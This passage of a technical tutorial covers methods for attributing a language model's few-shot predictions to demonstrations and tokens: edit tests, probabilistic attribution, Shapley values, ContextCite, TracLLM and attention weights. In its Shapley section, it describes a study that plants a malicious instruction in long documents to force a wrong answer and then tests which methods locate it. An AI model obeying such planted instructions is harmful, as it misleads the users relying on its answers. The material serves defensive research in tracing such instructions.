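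Gao and Gao also ran the cleanest test of whether a model uses the link between a sentence and its label. They built pairs of prompts that match token for token, except that a sentence of the other class replaces the original in one demonstration. The template, positions and labels stay the same. On prompts with six demonstrations, the swap lowered the margin by 2.87 nats on average, while substituting a different sentence of the same class and length raised it by only 0.08. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the sentence's class rather than its wording. The size of the effect varied, and a similar experiment with Llama-3.2-3B gave a drop of only 0.23. Like a label flip, the swap measures the effect of contrary evidence, so it does not estimate the effect of removing the demonstration.

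### Averaging over the words that could have stood there

The effect of replacing a word depends on which word replaces it. One solution is to average over every word that could have appeared in its place, giving more weight to more likely words. Kim and colleagues did this for classifiers, with weights from BERT. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues) extends the idea to GPT-style models, taking the weights from the same model that gave the answer.

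Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ the response and $\mu$ the position of the token to score. The score is

$$A_\mu = \ln \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{-\mu})}$$

Here $p_{-\mu}$ is the prompt with the token at $\mu$ unknown. Unlike in a deletion, the position still exists and the prompt keeps its length. To get the denominator, we sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$P(r \mid p_{-\mu}) = \sum_v P(r \mid p_{\mu \to v})\, w(v)$$

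The first factor is the probability of the response when $v$ stands at $\mu$, which takes one run of the model. The weight $w(v)$ is the probability that $v$ stands there given the rest of the prompt, on both sides. A GPT-style model can't provide this directly, because it predicts each token only from the text before it. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence, solves the problem:

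$$w(v) = \frac{P(v \mid \text{before})\; P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, v)}{\sum_u P(u \mid \text{before})\; P(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, u)}$$

"Before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of $\mu$. Both factors in the numerator are next-token probabilities, or products of them, so the model's outputs are enough to compute the formula.

As an illustration, take "ignored" in the query, "The staff ignored us all evening →", and pretend that only three words could stand there.

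| Word | P(word given text before) | P(text after given word) | Product | Weight | P("bar") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| greeted | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.00010 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| watched | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.0002, gives the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The average probability of "bar" is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.441, and the score is ln(0.72/0.441) = 0.49 nats. This means "bar" is about 1.6 times as probable when the word is "ignored" as when the word is hidden.

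This score measures support for "bar" alone. To get a contrastive score, we can also compute the score for "foo" and subtract it from the score for "bar". If the three words give "foo" probabilities of 0.18, 0.65 and 0.40, the average is 0.459, the score for "foo" is ln(0.18/0.459) = −0.94, and the difference is 1.43 nats. So "ignored" mattered more for the choice between the labels than the score for "bar" suggests.

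There is another way to read the score. Bayes' rule also gives

$$A_\mu = \ln \frac{P(p_\mu \mid p_{-\mu}, r)}{P(p_\mu \mid p_{-\mu})}$$

which compares how probable the original token is with and without knowledge of the response. In the example, learning that the answer was "bar" raises the probability of "ignored" from 0.30 to 0.216/0.441, or 0.49. Since this probability can't exceed one, the score can never be higher than minus the log of the token's weight. For "ignored" the ceiling is 1.20 nats. For a token that the context makes 95% certain, it is 0.05.

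This ceiling matters for few-shot prompts because arrows and line breaks repeat so regularly that the rest of the prompt makes them nearly certain. They would therefore score close to zero even if deleting them destroyed the model's accuracy. The score measures only what a token's identity adds to what the other tokens imply, so deciding whether to keep the arrows requires testing the prompt without them.

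Shilpika and colleagues computed the score for eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion weights on seven prompts. The prompts were story continuations and short questions, such as "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?", and none was a few-shot classification. One prompt began with the word "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct splits into two tokens. The second token, "age", got a negative score, meaning the model's response would have been more probable with other tokens in its place. A leading alternative was "entence", as in "Sentence". The model gave a more coherent response when they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", and an equally coherent one when they changed it to the nonsense word "Passentence".

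They also compared the score with five other methods on six of the models, using four tests of faithfulness. In most cases it was better than the others or close to them. But the tests replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which may favour a score that is also based on replacement. Seven prompts are also too few to rank the methods. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win on at least six of the seven prompts about 6% of the time. The experiments show that one can compute the score and that unusual values are worth investigating, but not that it would pick out the right demonstration in a long prompt or a large model.

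The main obstacle to averaging over replacement tokens is the amount of computation, since each position needs a run for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt would take six million runs, compared with 41 for leave-one-out. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of runs by ignoring words with a probability below 0.00001 and rescaling the other weights, and Shilpika and colleagues propose a similar shortcut as future work. Scoring a whole demonstration this way is infeasible because there are too many possible sentences to run. One would have to sample replacement sentences from the model and average over those.

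### When the edited prompt is too strange

The main objection to all these edits is that they may produce prompts unlike any in the model's training data. The answer might then change because the prompt is unusual, even if the edit removed no information the model had used.

The strangeness of some edited texts is easy to measure. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replaced 10% to 50% of the words in film reviews and measured the probability that two versions of Gemma, a model with two billion weights, assigned to the result. They counted a text as out of distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three ways of choosing which words to replace.

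| Replacement | Gemma fine-tuned on the task | General instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Words written by another model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The last column is the relevant one because few-shot prompting normally uses a general model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each hidden word with a mask token and claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. The results in that column cast doubt on the claim. Most GPT-style models, unlike BERT, are not trained to use a mask token. However, a text full of mask tokens is improbable almost by definition, and this does not prove that the model can no longer choose labels reliably. These edits also changed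 much more of the text than replacing one word would.

More direct evidence of harm comes from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They study a systematic drift towards one class when parts of the input are missing. In one case, an image classifier changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the drift by comparing how often the model gives each label on damaged and on intact inputs:

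$$\text{bias} = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $q(y)$ is the share of damaged inputs that get label $y$, and $p(y)$ is the same share for intact inputs. If a model answers "foo" and "bar" equally often on intact prompts but "foo" 70% of the time after random edits, the bias is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.08 nats.

A drift like this can badly distort an attribution. If every deletion moves the margin 0.4 nats towards "foo", a demonstration with no influence will get a score of 0.4 for "bar". Sridhar and colleagues correct for the drift with a linear adjustment to the label scores, fitted so that the answers on damaged inputs match those on intact ones. For two labels, the adjustment has only six parameters. It often worked as well as or better than retraining the model, while replacement methods, which for text meant dropping the words, gave inconsistent results. The adjustment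 can remove an overall lean towards one label, but it can't determine how much of a particular demonstration's score comes from lost information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, partly answer the objection before giving their own version of it. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what changed the prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. They still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, because people expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from its data, and the model's response to these inputs may depend instead on factors such as its random starting weights. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and we then test it by replacing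 the word with a mask token. Every score depends on the classifier's output for an input that contains only the mask token, which was not in its training data.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on damaged inputs too. This lowered their models' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. It is a good solution for someone already training a classifier. For a large general model it is impractical, and by their reasoning, the retrained model would not be the one whose answer needed explaining.

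How much the objection matters depends on the question. If the question is what will happen when a user deletes D2, the edited prompt is exactly what the user would send, and a list of three demonstrations is an ordinary prompt. Any side effects of the deletion are part of the answer. The objection is much stronger against a claim that the model relied on the word "cold" when the evidence comes from a prompt with that word deleted from the middle of a sentence.

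The evidence conflicts on which edit disturbs models least. Hase and colleagues removed between 20% and 80% of the tokens from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Accuracy held up best with attention masking and mask tokens. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse, and averaging over plausible words was often more than 10 points worse. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results, by contrast, mask tokens were among the strangest edits and plausible words were the least strange. The results differ partly because BERT and RoBERTa learned to handle masks. The measures also differ, since a plausible word can lower accuracy by changing a sentence's meaning while the text stays natural. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens, but it is better to report them separately because an average can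 hide a disagreement that would have been a useful warning.

### Control edits

A good control edit disturbs the prompt as much as the test edit but should not change the answer. Gao and Gao's same-class swap does this well. For D2, changing "cold" to "fresh" tests the effect of the class, and changing it to "late" is the control, provided each word is a single token.

Their figure of 0.08 nats is an average over many prompts, but someone explaining a single answer also needs the spread. Suppose the change to "fresh" lowers the margin by 1.0 nat. If five control words change it by −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and 0, the effect of "fresh" is clearly larger than theirs. If they change it by −0.9, 0.8, −0.7, 0.9 and −0.1, the average is still zero, but the effect of "fresh" could easily be due to the particular word chosen. Same-class swaps also depend on someone's judgement of what counts as the same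 class, and they don't work for template tokens, which have no class.

Using another model to write natural replacements addresses the strangeness of the edited text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained editor models to fill blanks so that the text fitted a chosen label. Their results agreed well across editors, whereas other kinds of replacement ranked attribution methods inconsistently for the general model. But the editor writes text to fit the rival label, so the replacement contains opposing evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may find shortcuts that flip the model's answer for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning.

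Where no matched replacement exists, one can compare the edit with random edits of the same size. Gao and Gao made this kind of comparison inside the model. They disabled six attention heads that they had identified as carrying class information to the labels, and the effect was no larger than that of disabling six random heads from the same layers. Without that comparison, the drop would have seemed to confirm that the identified heads carried this information. Random edits to a prompt also remove useful information, so the comparison can show that a part matters more than a typical part of the same size, but a part that fails this test may still matter.

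### A short protocol

1. Decide which question to answer and choose the edit to fit. To repair a prompt, delete whole demonstrations. To test whether the model uses a sentence's class, swap the sentence and keep everything else identical.
2. Fix the foil and measure the margin on the full prompt. Run the same prompt several times to see how much the number varies by itself.
3. Edit one part at a time. Check that the tokens outside the edited part are unchanged and that the prompt still ends with the cue for a label.
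4. Record the probabilities of both labels along with the margin. If their total collapses, treat the edit as a broken format and discard the score.
5. For each edit, make at least five control edits of the same length, using same-class replacements where possible and random edits otherwise. Disregard any score that falls within the range of the controls.
6. Repeat the most important comparisons with a second kind of edit. If deleting D2 and masking it give opposite signs, report both.
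7. For a claim about demonstrations in general, repeat the whole procedure on many queries and estimate the uncertainty by resampling them. Gao and Gao do this with 4,000 resamples, comparing each edited prompt with its own original.

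## Sharing credit among demonstrations that overlap or interact

Editing one part at a time can badly understate a demonstration's influence when another demonstration does the same job. D2 and D4 both pair a complaint with "bar". Suppose that, with D1 and D3 always in place, the margins for "bar" over "foo" are these:

| Prompt | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| All four demonstrations | 1.4 |
| Without D2 | 1.3 |
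| Without D4 | 1.2 |
| Without D2 and D4 | −1.0 |

Leave-one-out gives D2 a score of 0.1 and D4 a score of 0.2, but removing both lowers the margin by 2.4 nats and changes the answer to "foo". The individual scores are low because each demonstration is tested while the other is still in the prompt.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) found this problem in long contexts. They inserted a malicious instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in a document, then used several attribution methods to look for the passages responsible. In documents of about 11,000 words, only 17% of the passages selected by leave-one-out contained the instruction, compared with 68% for Shapley values, which measure each passage's effect in many combinations.

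Some of the 2.4 nats may come from the presence of the word "bar" in the prompt rather than from the two complaints. Without D2 and D4, "bar" no longer appears in the prompt, and a model is much less likely to answer with a nonsense word it has not seen. To check this, one could keep both "bar" labels and change only the sentences before them.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a prompt, it measures how much adding each part changes the model's output, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

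With D1 and D3 fixed, D2 and D4 can be added in two orders. If D2 is added first, it raises the margin from −1.0 to 1.2, a gain of 2.2, and D4 then raises it by 0.2. If D4 is added first, it raises the margin by 2.3, and D2 then raises it by 0.1. The average gains are 1.15 for D2 and 1.25 for D4, which sum to the total gain of 2.4.

For $n$ parts, let $N$ be the set of all of them and $v(S)$ the margin when only the parts in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

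$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which the parts in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. With four parts, it is 1/4 when $S$ is empty, 1/12 for each of the three single parts, 1/12 for each of the three pairs, and 1/4 when $S$ contains all three other parts. Leave-one-out uses only the comparison in which all three other parts are present.

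This is the only formula that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the difference between the full prompt's margin and the margin with no parts present.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every set of other parts get the same score.
- Null player: a part that never changes the margin gets zero.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of two quantities, each part's score is the sum of its scores for those quantities.

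Shapley values are linear, so a demonstration's Shapley value for the margin is its value for the log-probability of "bar" minus its value for the log-probability of "foo".

Efficiency depends on the model's output when all the parts are removed. Naudot and colleagues use the output on an empty input as the starting point, since a language model still produces text in that case. Removing every demonstration from the running example would leave only "The staff ignored us all evening →", after which the model would hardly ever write "foo" or "bar". Larger sets are also affected, because seven of the 16 possible sets of demonstrations lack at least one of the two labels. One remedy is to keep one demonstration of each label in every prompt and divide the credit among the rest, but those two then get no scores.

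### Sampling orders to save runs

An exact calculation needs the margin for every subset of the $n$ parts, which takes $2^n$ runs. That is 16 runs for four demonstrations, 65,536 for 16, and over four billion for 32.

The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of the demonstrations. For each order, one starts with no demonstrations, adds them one at a time and records how much the margin changes at each step. A demonstration's estimated score is its average change over $M$ orders, and this takes about $Mn$ runs. The idea dates back at least to work by Mann and Shapley in 1962, which *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) cites as background for its own sampling method.

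Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a bound on the error. Suppose the margins of all the possible prompts lie within a range of width $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}$$

of the exact value. (Their full bound has another term, because they train a small network to stand in for $v$. It disappears when $v$ comes from running the model itself.) The bound is very cautious. For 16 demonstrations and margins that span 4 nats, guaranteeing an error below 0.2 nats with 95% probability takes about 5,200 shuffles, or 83,000 runs, which is more than the exact calculation needs. In practice, it is better to look at how much the recorded changes vary. If a demonstration's changes have a standard deviation of 1 nat, 50 shuffles give a standard error of 0.14 nats and cost 800 runs.

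The axioms assume that the same prompt always gives the same value, which is not true of estimates from sampled answers. Naudot and colleagues worked out which of the first three axioms survive:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, sampling afresh each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, storing and reusing each result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
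| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails because most sets enter the calculation more than once, with opposite signs, and two estimates from the same prompt may not cancel. The prompt with D2 but not D4 has a true margin of 1.2. If we use a second estimate of 1.5 for D4's score, D4 gets 1.10 instead of 1.25. The scores for D2 and D4 then sum to 2.25, although the margin changed by 2.4.

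Storing each result and reusing it restores the exact sum, but the stored value can still be wrong. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing results may also make the model look more predictable than it is. The two "yes" columns are also weaker than they seem because they concern measured values. A demonstration with no real effect is unlikely to get exactly zero, since sampling would have to give the same result with and without it every time.

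The sliding window in the table calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time and leaves all other parts in the prompt. This saves many runs, but a window of two would never remove D2 and D4 together, because D3 is between them. It would miss the redundancy just as leave-one-out does.

### The same demonstrations in another order

The Shapley value treats $v$ as a function of a set, so it ignores the order of the demonstrations in a prompt. But the prompts D1, D2, D3, D4 and D4, D3, D2, D1 can give different margins. Four demonstrations have 16 subsets but form 65 different prompts, counting every ordering of every subset.

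The calculation can add demonstrations in any order, but to explain one prediction, we should keep them in their original order in the prompt. If a shuffle adds D4 and then D2, the prompt should still list D2 before D4. Each set of demonstrations then corresponds to one prompt, so the axioms apply.

The alternative is to place the demonstrations in the shuffled order as well. The average then covers many arrangements, so it estimates how useful a demonstration is in general more than what it did in this particular prompt. That suits someone choosing demonstrations for future use. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024) have a similar goal in *DemoShapley*, which uses Shapley-style scores to select good demonstrations and find ones with corrupted data.

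Mixing the two approaches causes errors. The cache that Naudot and colleagues use ignores order, which is reasonable for a list of symptoms, but with shuffled demonstrations it would return one prompt's margin for another. Keeping the original order also has a limitation. D4 is always last when it is present, so its score combines the effects of its content and its position.

### Linear surrogates

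Another approach is to fit a simple formula that predicts the margin from which demonstrations are present. Researchers had long done this for other classifiers, notably in a method called LIME, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues brought it to the contexts of language models with ContextCite. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random vectors of ones and zeros, with one entry per part. Each part has a one with probability 1/2, which means it stays in the prompt.
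2. Run the model on each reduced prompt and record the probability $p$ of the original response.
3. Convert each probability to $y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logit transform. Probabilities stop at zero and one, which a sum of weights does not respect, whereas log-odds can take any value.
4. Fit a weight for each part, so that the sum of the weights of the parts present, plus a constant, comes close to $y$. The weights are the attribution scores.

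For the last step, ContextCite uses a form of regression called LASSO. With $m$ reduced prompts, it chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(y_j - b - w \cdot v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

where $v_j$ is the $j$-th vector of ones and zeros. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences usually matter for a given statement, so this penalty lets them get by with few runs. If $k$ of $d$ parts matter, the number of runs has to grow only in proportion to $k \log d$. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

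For a two-label classifier, $y$ should be the margin, which compares "bar" only with "foo". The log-odds of the class-token probability compares "bar" with every other token in the vocabulary. When "bar" has probability 0.72, its log-odds is ln(0.72/0.28), or 0.94.

To see what the fit does with redundancy, take the four prompts in the table at the start of this section and leave out the penalty. With all four on/off combinations present, the weight for D2 is the average margin with D2 minus the average without it:

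$$\frac{1.4+1.2}{2} - \frac{1.3-1.0}{2} = 1.15$$

The weight for D4 is 1.25, and the constant is −0.475. The weights equal the Shapley values and divide the credit sensibly, but the formula describes the model poorly. It predicts a margin of 1.93 with both demonstrations, where the true margin is 1.4, and −0.48 with neither, where the true margin is −1.0. All four predictions are off by about half a nat.

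With more than two parts, the weights and the Shapley values generally differ, because the random vectors are equally likely to produce any set, while the Shapley formula gives extra weight to very small and very large sets. Kernel SHAP recovers the Shapley values by weighting the regression in the same way as the formula. In a comparison by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, equal weighting found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few runs. Equal weighting also seems better for few-shot prompts, because with eight demonstrations of each label, fewer than 1% of random sets have no demonstrations of some label, whereas every order in a Shapley calculation starts from an empty prompt.

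Cohen-Wang and colleagues also scored single words instead of sentences, and found that the weights then predicted the effects of removals less well. They suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Demonstrations should suit the method better than ordinary sentences in one respect, since each is a separate case. In running text, deleting one sentence can change what "he" refers to in the next.

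### Two measures of quality

Two measures are in common use for checking scores against the model. They are easiest to follow with a full set of numbers, so suppose that D1 always adds 0.3 nats to the margin and D3 always takes away 0.4, whatever else is present. The scores for the four demonstrations are then:

| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
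| Shapley | 0.3 | 1.15 | −0.4 | 1.25 |

The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the output after removing the $k$ parts with the highest scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the fall in the response's log-probability, but the test also works with the margin. For $k = 2$, leave-one-out selects D1 and D4, whose removal lowers the margin by 0.5, while Shapley selects D2 and D4, whose removal lowers it by 2.4. For $k = 1$, leave-one-out selects D1, for a drop of 0.3, and Shapley selects D4, for a drop of 0.2. No method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out at $k = 1$, because leave-one-out ranks parts by exactly the quantity that the test measures. The top-1 drop alone therefore can't reveal leave-one-out's weakness.

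The linear datamodeling score tests whether the scores predict the effects of removing random sets of parts. For each random set, we add up the scores of the parts that remain, and then calculate the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the actual outputs. Here are five reduced prompts:

| Demonstrations kept | Actual margin | Sum of Shapley scores | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
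| D1, D2 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 0.4 |
| D2, D4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| D3, D4 | 1.0 | 0.85 | −0.2 |
| D2, D3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.3 |
| D1, D3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For $m$ prompts, where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of prompt $j$, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum_j d_j^2 / (m(m^2-1))$. Ranking by the Shapley sums swaps the top two prompts and leaves the rest in the correct order, so the correlation is 0.9. Ranking by the leave-one-out sums puts the last prompt third, although it has lost both complaints, and the correlation is 0.7.

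The linear datamodeling score can be high even when the errors are large, because it uses only ranks. The Shapley scores get 0.9 on it here even though they overstate the gap between the second and third prompts by one nat. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few random removals and testing the scores on them before trusting an attribution. For a few-shot prompt, it makes sense to report the typical error in nats on those removals along with the correlation.

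By these measures, ContextCite did better than attention weights, gradients and text similarity across several question-answering and summarisation datasets, even with 32 runs. The measures favour scores that predict the effects of removing text, and ContextCite fits its weights to predict those effects. They suit the counterfactual question, but they don't show that ContextCite's scores are the best for answering other questions.

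### Making it cheaper

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that explaining an answer with even 32 runs takes 32 times as much compute as producing it, though the runs can be done in parallel and used to explain several statements in one response. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through long conversations with AI agents, used 64 runs for each ContextCite call. Running the removals on a smaller model takes less compute, but Liu and colleagues found that smaller models give less faithful scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces the compute by learning once which attention heads predict the effects of removals.

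Wang and colleagues' method, TracLLM, reduces the number of runs by searching in groups for the $K$ texts that contribute most. It splits the context into somewhat more than $K$ groups, estimates a Shapley value for each, keeps the $K$ with the highest values, halves them and repeats until each group is a single text. With 200 texts, $K = 5$ and 20 shuffles per round, this takes about 1,200 runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring every text separately. Most few-shot prompts are too short to benefit. With 16 demonstrations and $K = 4$, the search scores eight groups in each of two rounds, which takes as much work as scoring the 16 demonstrations directly. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel, as they can when paragraphs are scored before sentences.

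TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% or so of a text's recorded changes, because a text may matter in just a few combinations. This makes overlapping texts easier to find, but the scores no longer divide the credit. If we kept only the larger of the two changes for each complaint in the running example, D2 would get 2.2 and D4 would get 2.3, which add up to 4.5, although the whole effect is 2.4. A demonstration that usually hurts but occasionally helps could also get a positive score.

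On the documents with planted instructions, 94% of the passages that TracLLM selected contained the instruction, compared with 72% for ContextCite with 500 runs. But running the model on each passage by itself also reached 94%, in about 4 seconds instead of 404. This worked because a single copy of the instruction was enough to produce the wrong answer. Testing demonstrations one at a time would work badly. A prompt containing only D2 has "bar" as its only label, so almost any demonstration labelled "bar" would appear to support the answer.

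In the newest approach, the number of runs doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the leave-one-out scores of all tokens at once. They give each token a masking strength $w_i$ between 0 and 1, rather than only keeping or removing it. Before each attention head normalises its weights, they multiply the token's weight by $1 - w_i$, so $w_i = 1$ masks the token from every other position.

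The method then expands the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt. This approximates the effect of turning a dial as its slope plus corrections for curvature and higher-order terms. One backward pass through the model gives the exact slopes for all tokens. To estimate the corrections, the method turns all the dials at once by random amounts and combines the results, a technique called sketching. The few tokens with the least certain estimates get an ordinary leave-one-out run.

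For an error in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the number of evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the same kind of evaluation can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the model to be stable, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If $T^{(r)}$ contains all the coefficients of order $r$, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, stability requires

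$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1$$

where $\alpha$ is some function that does not depend on $r$. The error is then at most $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$ for every token, with a probability that the user can choose.

Strong interactions weaken this guarantee. If D2 and D4 were parts of a long prompt and their redundancy came entirely from second-order terms, $\alpha(4)$ would have to be at least 24. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the error bound would then be at least 0.24 nats, which is larger than either of their leave-one-out scores. The proof also has large constants, which lead to about 92,000 evaluations at that $\varepsilon$ and 95% confidence. Each evaluation takes more compute than a normal run, so the guarantee saves no compute on shorter prompts.

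The method may work much better than the proof guarantees, but there is little evidence so far. Liaw and colleagues tested it on one prompt with 12 short passages and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and they describe the test as a proof of concept. The coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires. The researchers note that computing every score directly may be faster for so few passages. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, even a perfect estimate would give 0.1 and 0.2 for the running example.

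### When one number per demonstration is not enough

Some prompts cannot be described accurately with one score per demonstration. Wang and colleagues give the example of a context containing "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", followed by a question about whether Alice or Charlie is taller. Neither sentence alone supports the answer. Demonstrations would behave this way if, for example, a model used a label only after seeing it twice.

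Here are three imaginary prompts in which D2 and D4 together raise the margin by 2 nats:

| | Neither | D2 only | D4 only | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| They work independently | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, but deleting D2 would have no effect in the top row and would remove all 2 nats in the bottom row. No other pair of scores would describe the bottom row, because each score would have to be zero to match its demonstration's effect alone, yet the two would have to add up to 2.

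The missing information is the interaction between the two demonstrations:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{D2 only}) - v(\text{D4 only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

This is −2 in the top row, 0 in the middle and 2 in the bottom row. For the margins at the start of this section, it is 1.4 − 1.2 − 1.3 − 1.0, or −2.1, which indicates heavy overlap. Comparing the sum of the leave-one-out scores with the effect of removing both demonstrations also reveals these problems. The demonstrations overlap if the sum is much less than the joint effect, and depend on each other if it is much more.

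*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that simple transformers can't represent a sum of separate token contributions, except in trivial cases, which is a reason to expect demonstrations to interact. The cause is softmax, which makes attention weights sum to 1. For example, a head might give equal weight to every demonstration and average their evidence, counting "bar" as +1 and "foo" as −1. Adding a "bar" demonstration to one "bar" and one "foo" would raise the average from 0 to 1/3, but adding it to two "bar" demonstrations would leave the average at 1.

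That result rules out an exact sum, but a sum can still be a good approximation for a particular prompt. In the example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found two that mattered, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. They expect the approximation to fail when many parts contain the same information. Few-shot prompts are particularly prone to this because they repeat a small set of labels and often include several similar cases.

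For a prompt with up to about ten demonstrations, one can run every subset, at most 1,024 prompts, and calculate everything exactly. With 16 demonstrations, removing each one and each pair takes 137 runs, including the full prompt, and gives the interaction of every pair in the presence of the other 14. These runs would reveal the overlap between D2 and D4, but not a group of three "bar" demonstrations of which any one is enough. Removing all the demonstrations that share a label or a topic can test for such groups and takes few extra runs.

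## Reading attention weights

Testing demonstrations by removing them takes extra runs of the model, from a handful to many thousands. The original run already computes the attention weights, so reading them usually takes almost no extra computation, though some fast implementations never store the weights, so they have to be recomputed. Choosing how to combine the weights from different heads is harder, because different methods can rank the same demonstrations in different orders.

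### One head, or the average of all of them

Let $a^{\ell h}_{ij}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives from position $i$ to position $j$, and let $T$ be the final position, the last arrow in the running example. The simplest score for token $j$ is the weight from one head:

$$S_j = a^{\ell h}_{Tj}$$

Which words get high attention weights depends on the choice of head. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a football report and a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini put high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer. Two other heads put high weights on seemingly unrelated words. In a model with 1,152 heads, someone who looks through enough of them will probably find one that fits the explanation they had in mind, so a head picked after looking at the prompt is poor evidence for that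 explanation.

Averaging over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer avoids the choice:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{\ell h}_{Tj}$$

The average attention weight across heads counts every head equally, whether or not it affects the answer, and attention sinks tend to dominate it. It can also be nearly the same whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that tell a language model not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way.

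For a one-token label, the weights have to come from the last arrow. If someone appends the answer "bar" to the prompt and reads the weights there, they get weights the model computed after the label was fixed.

### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, a method from 2020, tries to account for the mixing of information between positions by tracing the weights back to the original tokens. It treats each layer's output as an equal mix of what a position already held and what it attended to, and multiplies these mixtures together:

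$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\bar A_\ell + I), \qquad R = \tilde A_L\,\tilde A_{L-1}\cdots \tilde A_1, \qquad S_j = R_{Tj}$$

where $\bar A_\ell$ is the table of layer $\ell$'s weights averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for each position keeping its own content.

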